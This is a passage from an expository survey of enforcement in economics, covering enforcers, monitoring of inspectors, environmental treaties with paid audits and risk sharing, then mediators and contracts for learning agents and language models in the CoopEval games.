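In the model so far, everyone sees everything that happens. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider a large population whose members meet at random in small groups, each with some producers and some enforcers. Producers choose their effort before they know whom they have met. If everyone still learns what happened in every group, the results are almost the same.

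If people see only their own meetings, and perhaps a few others at random, a collapse has to spread from one witness to the next. With enforcers, a producer stops working only after seeing someone shirk and go unpunished, rather than after simply seeing someone shirk, so the threat against a lazy enforcer takes longer to have its full effect. One-time punishment still sustains more effort than community pressure alone if punishment is effective enough, or if people are patient enough and there is no upper limit on the harm that enforcers can do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky don't know what the best plan is when people see so few meetings.

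Further results hold if people also learn what happened in each partner's most recent meeting. An enforcer who fails to punish then faces the consequences immediately, because the next partners already know. One-time punishment can sustain as much effort as is possible when everyone sees everything, if that level of effort is high enough. One-time punishment is also the best plan when punishment is effective, the enforcers know the whole history (as police who share records might), and producers don't treat partners differently because of who they are.

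When enforcers know less than producers, a group can do slightly better by exploiting the enforcers' ignorance. Acemoglu and Wolitzky construct a "three strikes and you're out" plan for an example with four producers and two enforcers. If the same producer sees someone shirk three times in a row, but with different enforcers present, that witness stops working for good. The enforcer at the third offence doesn't know this and punishes the shirker, believing that cooperation will continue. The shirker therefore suffers both the punishment and the loss of the witness's cooperation, two penalties that normally weaken each other. The plan raises the highest effort only from 493.827 to 493.830.

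Enforcers also make the group less vulnerable to accidents. When producers rely on withdrawing cooperation, a single slip by one person can start a collapse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite accounts of Somalia in which small offences led to feuds or even tribal wars. With one-time punishment, a producer has to slip and an enforcer has to fail to respond before cooperation can collapse. If each accident happens independently one time in a hundred, both happen together one time in 10,000. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model doesn't cover another common error, in which honest effort looks like shirking.

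### Testing a monitor nobody can watch

In all these cases, someone other than the enforcer can see whether a shirker went unpunished. But often only the inspector knows whether an inspection took place. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look either.

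In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He has to count the money to be sure of his wage. American airports test their baggage inspectors similarly, by adding pictures of bombs to the images on their screens.

The same method can motivate an inspector who watches a worker. Suppose inspecting costs the inspector 1, and the owner secretly tells the worker to be idle one time in five. The owner pays the inspector 1.25 for correctly reporting work and 5 for correctly reporting idleness. An inspector who looks is always right and averages 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, or 1 after the cost of looking. One who always reports "work" without looking averages 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and one who always reports "idle" averages 0.2 × 5 = 1. Looking is therefore as good as guessing,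 and raising both rewards would make it better.

Tests waste some of the worker's time, so the owner would like to make them rare, but rarer tests require a larger reward for the inspector who passes one. If the worker is idle only one time in a hundred, the inspector must receive 100 for correctly reporting it. The worker could also ruin the test by telling the inspector about the secret instruction. Rahman acknowledges this weakness but points out that the plan gives the worker no reason of their own to reveal it.

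Rahman's method ends the chain of guards with an owner who keeps the tests secret and pays as promised. The inspector could not take over this role, because an inspector who had to pay the worker's wage would rather not verify the work.

### An enforcer who takes too much

An enforcer might also rob honest producers, as the French crown robbed the Flemish merchants. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that, under their plan, an enforcer who fails to punish already faces the worst possible outcome, the end of all cooperation. If people notice theft as easily as they notice a failure to punish, the same threat deters both.

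This works less well if the enforcer can skip a punishment and seize goods at the same time. Suppose the enforcer in the group of five could seize goods worth S at any time. An enforcer who has to punish a shirker could instead save y by not punishing, take S, and accept the collapse of cooperation. To prevent this, future cooperation must be worth at least y + S to the enforcer. If S is 0.5, the highest effort that one-time punishment can sustain falls from 2.94 to 1.80. If S is more than about 0.73, one-time punishment cannot sustain any effort.

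*Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (Aldashev and Zanarone, 2014) models a ruler who can enforce an employer's promise to pay a worker. Punishing an employer who doesn't pay is costly to the ruler, while seizing a share of what people earn costs the ruler nothing. The ruler is therefore tempted both to skip punishments and to take more than the agreed taxes. If the ruler does either, all cooperation ends.

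Suppose the wage is 4 and the ruler could seize half of it. If employer, worker and ruler rely only on the threat to stop dealing with each other, the future gains must be worth at least 6, because the employer must stand to lose at least 4 by not paying and the ruler at least 2 by seizing. If the ruler instead punishes employers who don't pay, the employer needs no share of the future gains, so they can all go to the ruler. The gains then have to outweigh only the larger of the ruler's two temptations, which are to seize 2 and to avoid the cost of punishing.

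State enforcement is therefore easier to sustain when punishment takes few resources. When it takes enough, private dealing works better, even if a court can always tell who broke a contract. Aldashev and Zanarone suggest that better weapons helped state courts replace the law merchant by reducing the resources needed for coercion. But the records of the Champagne fairs make it doubtful that there was a private system to replace.

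The model also implies that reforms help only if they address the ruler's stronger temptation. Better courts make workers more willing to work if the main danger is that the ruler won't enforce contracts, but not if it is that the ruler will seize their wages. Aldashev and Zanarone found a matching pattern among former European colonies, where better contract enforcement went with higher income and more foreign investment only if the ruler's power was sufficiently limited. To separate cause from effect, they used each country's legal origins and its population density in the 1500s, which is reliable only if those old differences affect today's economy solely through the institutions being studied. In the version published in 2017, they report that faster courts even harm development where rulers are relatively unconstrained.

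Private enforcers have a further reason to misbehave, because they profit from the danger they protect people against. Dixit (2003), in *On Modes of Economic Governance*, finds conditions under which a profit-seeking intermediary that supplies information and enforcement improves on having no enforcement, but the outcome is still not the best for society. *From Wild West to the Godfather* models a mafia that always has an incentive to prey on unprotected property, because this raises demand for its protection. Even honest protection can hurt people who can't afford it, because predators who avoid guarded property turn to unguarded property instead.

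## Enforcement that costs money: environmental treaties and shared risk

An enforcer with good reason to punish cheaters still has to identify them, and monitoring costs money even when everyone complies. That cost can determine whether an arrangement is worth enforcing.

Suppose an enforcer detects cheating with probability p and then imposes a penalty F. Players who care only about their average payoff comply if

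pF ≥ g,

where g is the gain from cheating. This is the deterrence condition. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, g is 1, and mutual cooperation raises each player's payoff by 1. Let monitoring cost each player 2p. The players need a detection probability of 1/F, so each pays 2/F.

| Penalty | Detection probability needed | Monitoring cost per player | Net benefit per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
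| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

With a penalty of 2, monitoring uses up the whole benefit of cooperation. With a smaller penalty, the players would be better off letting each other defect, and if the penalty is below 1, even certain detection would not deter them.

Large penalties with rare checks are therefore the cheapest way to deter people who don't mind risk. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the complications, including mistakes, the cost of imposing fines, and the need to leave offenders a reason not to do something worse. Law or custom also usually caps the penalty.

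Enforcement costs can limit what people can credibly promise, even if nobody ever asks the enforcer to act. Lacker (1990), in *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, models a debtor, a creditor and a court that charges them for its work. Suppose the debtor has 10 and a case costs 2. A debtor who promised 9 could pay 8.50 and keep 1.50. The creditor wouldn't sue, because the court would take the 1.50 towards its costs and charge the creditor the other 0.50. The largest credible promise is therefore 8. If the debtor paid only 7, the creditor would sue, because the remaining 3 would cover the court's costs and leave the creditor 1.

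### Treaties whose members pay for monitoring

A country can take advantage of an environmental treaty by staying out, or by joining and then cheating. Most models consider only the decision to join. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) adds the possibility of cheating and has the members pay an independent body to prevent it.

In the model, each of N identical countries decides whether to cut its pollution. A cut costs the country c and is worth b to every country, including the one that cuts. Since b is less than c, no country cuts on its own. But Nb is greater than c, so all of them would gain if every country cut. The examples below use b = 1 and c = 3.

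Suppose first that members can't cheat. A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists first used these two rules for cartels, and *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still treats them as standard. Here the stable treaty has three members. If there were four, one could leave, save 3 and lose only 1, because the other three would still find their cuts worthwhile. If one of three left, cuts would cost each of the remaining two 3 for a benefit of 2, so they would stop making them.

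A treaty with three members is very small if there are 100 countries. Each country would gain 97 if all 100 carried out the cut, but under this treaty the three members just break even and each outsider gains 3.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1998 that once countries have a reason to join, compliance costs nothing to enforce, because cheating would make the treaty collapse. McEvoy and Stranlund object that this works only if members can see each other's emissions cuts. Measuring a pollutant in the atmosphere doesn't show which country emitted it. A member that cheats in secret saves 3 and loses 1, so it gains 2.

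To deter this, each member pays the independent body to conduct random audits. Suppose each unit that the members pay raises the probability of an audit by 0.25, and the largest possible fine is 4. Each member must then pay 2, which brings the probability to 1/2 and the expected fine to 2. Membership now costs 5 in total, so a treaty needs five members to break even.

In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number that is at least

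c/b + (c − b)/(bαf),

where f is the largest fine and α is how much each unit of payment raises the probability of an audit. The first term is the size of the treaty without cheating, and the second is the number of extra members needed to cover the cost of monitoring.

| Number of countries | Total gain if enforcement is free | Total gain if members pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | No treaty |
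| 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 21 | 25 |
| 20 | 51 | 75 |

Costly enforcement makes treaties rarer, because some groups of countries are too small to cover the cost. But the treaties that form are larger and reduce pollution more. With more than eight countries, the total gain is also higher than if enforcement were free. All the extra gain goes to countries outside the treaty, since members break even in both cases.

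Any extra cost of membership would produce the same improvement as the cost of monitoring, because it would increase the number of countries that must take part before any of them benefits. McEvoy and Stranlund also warn that larger treaties may be harder to coordinate, and that countries might refuse to sign one that mainly benefits outsiders.

Inaccurate audits make monitoring more expensive. Suppose an audit wrongly accuses an honest member one time in four, and misses a cheat one time in four. If the body audits everyone, an honest member expects to pay 1 in fines and a cheat expects to pay 3. The difference of 2 is just enough to deter cheating, but each member has to pay 4 for monitoring instead of 2. McEvoy and Stranlund's formula then gives a treaty of seven members. The formula leaves out the wrongful fines, which would raise the number to eight unless members got the money back.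 If the two error rates add up to 1 or more, an honest member is at least as likely to be fined as a cheat, and no amount of monitoring will deter cheating.

### An experiment with costly enforcement

*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) tested the prediction that costly enforcement leads to more cooperation. In the experiment, 160 students played 13 rounds in groups of ten, with new groups every round. Contributing cost a student 7 and was worth 3 to everyone in the group. Students first chose whether to join an agreement to contribute, and could see how many others had already joined.

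In the version with enforcement, each member paid 8.08 for monitoring, faced an 80% chance of an audit, and paid a fine of 6 if an audit found they hadn't contributed. The expected fine of 4.8 was more than the 4 they could gain by cheating. In another version, nobody could cheat, but contributing cost 15.08, the same as contributing and paying for enforcement together.

| | Members required | How often an agreement formed | Members who complied | Average contributions per group |
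|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No cheating possible, low cost** | 3 | 96% | All | 4.10 |
| **No cheating possible, high cost** | 6 | 62% | All | 3.81 |
| **Members pay for enforcement** | 6 | 54% | 68% | 2.46 |
| **Members pay, and everyone must join** | 10 | 88% | 71% | 6.31 |

With paid enforcement, contributions fell from 4.10 to 2.46, although the model predicted a rise from three to six. Agreements that needed six members often failed to form, even when nobody could cheat, and nearly a third of members cheated when they could. Members who complied earned 7.67 on average, slightly less than the 8 they would have had without an agreement.

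McEvoy and colleagues find it puzzling that students cheated even though the expected fine exceeded the gain. But cheating lowered a student's average earnings by only 0.8 experimental dollars, or 8 US cents. As in the mediation experiment, an incentive that is barely strong enough in theory may be too weak in practice.

Requiring all ten to join worked much better, because nobody could profit by staying out. If everyone joined and complied, each would gain 30 − 15.08 = 14.92. The experimenters enforced this rule in the laboratory, but countries might find it hard to keep. If one refused to join, the other nine could still gain 11.92 each by going ahead without it, so their threat to abandon the treaty might not be credible.

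### Making penalties stronger or cheating less tempting

Real treaties often have weak penalties. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions quota faced a smaller quota in the next period, which matters only to a country that intends to stay and comply. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, instead threatens trade sanctions. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2025) examines a system in which countries pay a deposit and get it back if they comply. The penalty is then easier to impose, because nobody has to collect money from an unwilling state.

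Countries can also reduce g, the gain from cheating. Harstad describes treaties in which countries invest more in green technology than would otherwise be efficient. A country that has already built wind farms gains less from burning coal, so a milder punishment is enough to deter it.

Niesten, Squires and Watson (2021) study agreements in which a conservation group pays a local community to protect a natural resource. These agreements have no strong outside enforcer, so they rely largely on the threat that payments will stop. That threat deters overuse only if the group spends enough on monitoring to detect it.

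### Sharing risk when punishment uses up resources

So far, players have chosen between complying fully and cheating. They might also ask less of each other and so need less enforcement. Koeppl (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Risk Sharing when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, studies this choice for two people who insure each other against bad years.

Suppose that in each period one of two people, chosen at random, earns 1.8 and the other earns 0.2. Each person's well-being is the square root of what they consume, so both would prefer to consume 1 every period than face an even chance of 1.8 or 0.2. Whoever earns 1.8 is supposed to give the other 0.8, but can refuse and leave the arrangement for good.

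With a discount factor of δ = 0.6, full sharing fails. Someone who leaves in a good year immediately gains √1.8 − 1, or about 0.34. Leaving also lowers their average well-being by about 0.11 in each later period, but the present value of those losses is only 0.16.

The pair can address this by letting the high earner keep more. They can also pay for a punishment technology that would take away a share d of a leaver's present and future well-being. The technology costs them 4d² per period, whether or not anyone leaves. The table compares the best arrangements of each kind, using Koeppl's model and one of his cost functions. The last column shows the steady income that would be as good as each arrangement.

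| | Cost of punishment | High earner consumes | Low earner consumes | Equivalent steady income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | 0 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Partial sharing, no punishment** | 0 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 0.914 |
| **Equal sharing, enforced by punishment alone** | 0.022 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.989 |
| **Partial sharing and punishment** | 0.013 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 0.992 |

Koeppl proves that when full sharing can't sustain itself, some punishment is always worthwhile, because the first units of punishment cost almost nothing but allow a good deal more sharing. In the example, a punishment of d = 0.01 costs 0.0004 per period and reduces what the high earner must keep from 1.56 to about 1.42.

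He also proves that the pair should let the high earner consume somewhat more, rather than rely on punishment alone. Starting from equal sharing, a slight inequality does very little harm, because the high earner values a little extra consumption almost as much as the low earner misses it. It also gives the high earner more reason to stay, so the pair can spend less on punishment. For example, if the high earner consumes 0.01 more and the low earner 0.01 less, the saving on punishment raises each person's average consumption by about 0.0006, while the extra risk is as bad as losing about 0.00003.

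The argument for always using some punishment assumes that the first unit of punishment costs almost nothing. If a court has a large fixed cost, or if even mild punishment is expensive, the pair may do better without a court. The argument against relying on punishment alone is more robust because it assumes only that more punishment costs more.

In the example, the high earner's reward for staying is extra consumption in the same period. More generally, someone who gives up income today is also promised more in the future, so the two people's shares shift over time. The more unequal their shares, the harder it is to keep the disadvantaged person in the arrangement. For some cases with two income levels, Koeppl shows that the pair spends more on punishment when their shares are more unequal, and he finds the same pattern in simulations.

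Koeppl's enforcement technology needs only resources, so other incentives reduce the amount it uses. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, by contrast, penalties from other people can weaken the enforcer's reason to punish.

### Whether coercion weakens voluntary compliance

In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan give a reason besides cost to limit coercion. They argue that it can make people less inclined to keep promises they would otherwise have kept willingly. They conclude that some treaties should limit or exclude enforcement by courts and arbitrators, and that domestic courts should not enforce a treaty unless its framers clearly wanted them to. In *The Limits of Leviathan* (2006), they add that repeated dealings, reputation and a preference for reciprocity already provide most of the enforcement of international law.

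The economists Fehr and Gächter argue that many people return good treatment for its own sake, and that explicit incentives may displace this motive. Another argument is that keeping a promise freely shows that someone is trustworthy, and the threat of a large fine removes most of that signal.

If crowding out occurs, weak penalties are the most likely to backfire. Suppose someone can gain 1 in money by cheating but values keeping a promise at 1.2, so they comply without any penalty. If an expected fine of 0.5 reduced the value they put on the promise to 0.4, they would cheat. An expected fine of 1 would be enough even if it destroyed all their goodwill. An enforcer that meets the deterrence condition can still secure compliance, but it has to pay for monitoring that goodwill might have made unnecessary.

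In a review of *The Limits of Leviathan*, Posner (2007) calls the psychological evidence "rather thin" and doubts that it carries over from individuals to states. He also considers the signalling theory too sketchy to evaluate, though he thinks the book's main thesis needs neither argument. In the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, many members cheated despite the fines, but this can't settle the matter because no group could cheat without facing a fine.

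Countries may comply perfectly with a treaty that lacks enforcement because it asks very little of them, so good compliance is not strong evidence that enforcement is unnecessary. McEvoy and Stranlund describe a dispute in which Chayes and Chayes took such compliance as a sign that enforcement is rarely a real concern. Downs and colleagues replied that countries without a way to enforce promises may agree only to things that are easy to do.

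People sometimes choose contracts that leave a court less to enforce. Wu reports a contract experiment in which outsiders could verify only some levels of performance, and the parties often left out even terms that would have cost nothing to verify. These looser contracts did better than the available complete ones only when the parties were likely to trade again. Self-interest in future trade could explain that result without any change in goodwill. The result supports leaving more to voluntary compliance between states that expect to keep dealing with each other, but not in a one-time agreement.

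## Learning programs and language models with a mediator

Players in an equilibrium have no reason to leave it, but they first have to reach it. Programs that learn by trial and error start with more or less random behaviour, and language models have to work out how to play from a written description of the game. Researchers have tested whether such agents cooperate when a mediator or a contract makes cooperation an equilibrium.

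### Punishment while agents are still exploring

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compares two mediators for agents that learn by trial and error. One, the punishing mediator, chooses the combination of actions with the highest total payoff if every agent signs up. Otherwise, it has the agents who signed up act to hurt the others as much as possible.

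Nobody has to carry out this threat once all the agents have signed up. But learning agents sometimes act at random to find out what each choice leads to. If ten agents each sign up half the time, all ten do so in only about one round in a thousand. In almost all the remaining rounds, the mediator makes those who signed up punish the rest. On a restaurant booking platform, for example, it would send all the agents who signed up to a restaurant chosen by one who didn't, and many of them would get no table. Because the punishment also hurts the agents who carry it out, they learn not to sign up.

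McAleer and colleagues propose a gentler design, the Pareto mediator, which does not punish agents who opt out. Each agent submits an action and says whether the mediator may replace it. The mediator calculates what everyone would get from the submitted actions. It then replaces the actions of the agents who opted in to maximize their total payoff without leaving any of them worse off.

Suppose both players in the standard prisoner's dilemma sign up and submit "defect". They would get 1 each, so the mediator has both cooperate, which gives them 2 each. If one player instead stayed out and defected, that player would get only 1. If one submitted "cooperate" while the other still submitted "defect", the cooperator would get 0, because the mediator couldn't help that player without reducing the other's 3. In Aumann's example, both could submit "dare", which would give them nothing, and the mediator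 would have both yield for the full total of 8. To do this, the mediator has to know the payoffs and the submitted actions, not just who has signed up.

With two players, signing up with the Pareto mediator is never worse than taking the same action alone. In simulations with random games, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto mediator when there were two players with two actions each, but fell behind with more players or actions. In another simulation, where diners booked tables at 300 restaurants, the Pareto mediator did almost as well as a planner who assigned everyone a table. When the mediator and the planner both had little information about the diners' real tastes, the mediator did much better, because diners could decline its help.

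The two mediators differed most in Cleanup, a simple video game in which two agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. After training, the agents always signed up with the Pareto mediator. They never learned to sign up with the punishing mediator, because an agent that tried it usually found that the other had not signed up. The first agent then had to punish the other, and both did badly.

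### A free rider outside the group

With three or more players, the Pareto mediator can leave outsiders too well off. A game from *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) shows why. Each of three players has one unit and can keep it or put it in a common pool. The pool doubles, and all three share it equally. The table shows how much each player gains or loses compared with nobody contributing.

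| Number of contributors | Each contributor | Each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

If two players sign up and the third stays out, the Pareto mediator has the two contribute, since each then gets 1/3 instead of 0. The outsider gets 4/3, which is more than the 1 it would get by signing up.

Ivanov and colleagues had the same difficulty with a mediator that learned its plan while the agents learned theirs. They first trained it only to maximise the total payoff of the agents who signed up. It learned to contribute on behalf of any group of two or three, so two agents signed up and the third exploited them. Neither of the two had a reason to leave, because the mediator would not contribute for a single agent, so both would get 0 if one left.

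They then added two constraints. An agent that signs up must expect at least as much as it would get outside, and an agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by signing up. The first mediator violated the second constraint. To satisfy it, the mediator can contribute less often when an agent stays out. If it contributes with probability q for each of two members, the outsider averages 4q/3, which is no more than 1 if q is at most 3/4. At q = 3/4, the two members average 1/4 instead of 1/3. Never contributing would also deter the outsider, but would leave each member with 0 instead of 1/3.

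During training, each constraint has a weight that rises while the mediator violates it and falls when the mediator satisfies it with room to spare. The mediator therefore gives more weight to the payoffs of members who would do better outside, and negative weight to outsiders' payoffs. With two of three agents signed up, it learned to contribute 77% of the time, close to the ideal 75%. The next table gives the agents' average payoffs on a scale from 0, if nobody contributes, to 1, if everyone does.

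| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mediator** | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mediator trained only for total payoff** | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Mediator with both constraints** | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Longer commitments also helped. In a version of the game with many steps and three agents, the constrained mediator reached 0.48 when agents could leave after every step, but 0.99 when each commitment lasted ten steps. With the longer commitment, signing up had to benefit an agent only on average over the ten steps.

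### Six language models and four games

Language models can use a new mechanism without special training because they can read its rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They instructed each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels and did not name the game.

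| Game | What the players choose | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Cooperate or defect, with the standard payoffs | 1 | 2 |
| **Public goods, three players** | Keep one unit, or put it in a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | A number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number, but if the numbers differ, 2 points pass from the higher bidder to the lower | 2 | 5 |
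| **Trust game** | One player decides whether to invest more, while the other decides whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 |

Defection is dominant in the first two games, but the other two take more steps to solve. In the traveller's dilemma, naming 4 is never worse than naming 5, and is better if the other player names 5. Once nobody names 5, the same reasoning rules out 4 and then 3, which leaves 2. In the trust game, the second player always gains by keeping the returns, so the first does best not to invest.

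The models played each game once with no mechanism and then with five mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round. In the basic version, they saw their new partners' recent games, and in the extended version they also saw what those partners' earlier opponents had done before. The other two mechanisms were mediation and contracts, which need only one round.

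### Proposing a mediator and voting on it

Each model proposed its own mediator or contract. A mediator proposal specifies one action for each possible number of delegating players, and the mediator plays that action for every player who delegates. A good proposal in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect if one player delegates and cooperate if both do. A contract proposal sets a payment for each action, and a player who takes that action either receives the payment from the other players or pays it to them.

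Each model then saw all the proposals and could approve as many as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. In votes on mediators, each model could then delegate to the winning mediator or choose an action itself. In votes on contracts, each model decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if all of them signed, and then chose an action.

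Tewolde and colleagues held a vote because, with several similar proposals, the models would have to guess which one the others would use. For example, if two players delegated to separate copies of the good mediator, each copy would act for only one player and would defect.

### Why cooperation is possible under each mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all of these mechanisms except basic reputation. If every player strictly prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then each mechanism has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as that combination, and all the threats in it are credible. For repetition and extended reputation, the chance of another round must also be high enough.

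To prove the theorem for mediation, let M be a mediator that plays a if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays each delegating player's part in s. Suppose all players plan to propose M, approve only M, and delegate if M wins. If anything else wins, they plan to ignore it and play their own parts in s. These plans are easiest to check from the last decision back to the first.

If M has won, an agent that stays out gets at most its payoff from the equilibrium s, because M then plays s for the others. It does better by delegating, which gives it the higher payoff from a.

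If another mediator has won, the other players will play their parts in s themselves, and the remaining player can't do better than to do the same. Delegating wouldn't help, because the mediator could only choose one of that player's own actions.

In the vote, a player knows that M will lead to a and any other winner will lead to s, so approving only M gives the best chance of the better result. At the proposal stage, a player gains nothing by proposing something else, because the others would not approve it.

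The proof for contracts is similar, with payments large enough to make it a dominant strategy for each player to play their part in the action profile *a*. With basic reputation, or when players see only the last few rounds, as in the experiments, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, so the threats that sustain it may not be credible. Defecting throughout also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

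### What the models did

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods, where it usually kept its unit. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four games | After selection |
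|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Basic reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | |
| **Extended reputation** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

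The last column comes from a simulated population in which all six models start with equal shares and higher-scoring models displace the others over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this selection removes what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with each other, and payoffs rise to about 1. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the simulation for reputation because a model's payoff there depends on a changing series of partners.

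Selection also worked against models that had done well only because others played badly. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest as the population changed.

The models mostly gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. Under the mechanisms, their most common justifications were maximising their own payoff and responding to what rational opponents would do. GPT-5.2 classified the written reasoning of all the models except the version of Gemini that gave none.

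### Good proposals and weak players

Most of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was 80–89% in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o often failed in both of the latter games, Qwen often failed in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2 often failed in the public goods game.

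Contracts could do even better by making cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. Proposals achieved this 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude succeeded 83% of the time and the other models only 50–67%. A likely reason for the lower rates is that the trust game requires larger payments. Defecting gains a player 0.5 in the public goods game and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, but the second player in the trust game can gain 10 by keeping the returns, so a contract that moved only a few points would not be enough to make that player cooperate.

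Because of the vote, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. The models differed more in whether they then used the approved proposal.

| Average payoff over the four games | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning** | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning** | 0.85 | 1.14 |
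| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.24 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice in its written reasoning, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have had if everyone had defected. Payments from other players also explain how the Gemini models could score above 1.

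### Why mechanisms with the same guarantee did not work equally well

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the models still have to find it, and some mechanisms make this easier than others. Once everyone has signed a good contract, cooperation is each player's best choice whatever the others do, so players don't have to predict each other's moves, and an opponent's mistake doesn't make defecting the better choice.

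A mediator can't always offer this reassurance. In the trust game, suppose the mediator defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the second player cooperates without delegating, the first gets 6 by delegating but could have got 10 by investing independently. If the mediator instead cooperates on behalf of a lone delegator, the first player gets 0 against a defector but could have got 4 by defecting. So under either plan, delegating is a mistake against some opponents.

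Mediation also fails more easily in larger groups. Suppose a mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates, and each player independently delegates 80% of the time. Two players will both delegate 64% of the time, but three will all delegate only 51% of the time. This may help explain why mediation did much worse than contracts in the three-player game. A contract also needs everyone's signature, but the models signed more reliably than they delegated. After selection removed most of the unreliable models, the two mechanisms did equally well.

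Repetition and reputation require players to risk cooperating before they know how others will respond. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, even when the games were repeated.

Under reputation, the models also failed to reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. Under basic reputation in the prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

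Extended reputation did not help either. The models cooperated less when they had this extra information, perhaps because long histories confused them. The theorem needs it because a player who sees only that a partner defected can't tell whether the partner was cheating or punishing a cheat. In the law merchant model, traders don't have to interpret long histories because the judge reports only whether someone has an unpaid judgment. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that future research test a system that labels players as good or bad. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a related simplification, in which each agent sees a single score for how similar its partner is, without the history behind it, and reports that the score can induce cooperation.

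### How far the results carry over

The four games are small and may have appeared in the models' training data, which Tewolde and colleagues suggest is one reason the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. They ran each combination of game, mechanism and models only three times. The averages over more than 50,000 decisions are fairly reliable, but individual figures are not. Claude's 0.85 in the public goods game, for example, has a margin of ±0.62.

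Newer models have since replaced all six. The simulated selection only changes the shares of the original six, so it can't show how the newer models would behave or produce an agent designed to exploit the others.

Later studies have mostly changed the task rather than used stronger models. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 in a market for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit of the other two that it consumed. Agents therefore had to trade to gain anything, but the agent receiving an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing. In the mediated version, agents again proposed plans for a mediator and voted on them, and the winning mediator could carry out a trade for both sides, adjust it or cancel it.

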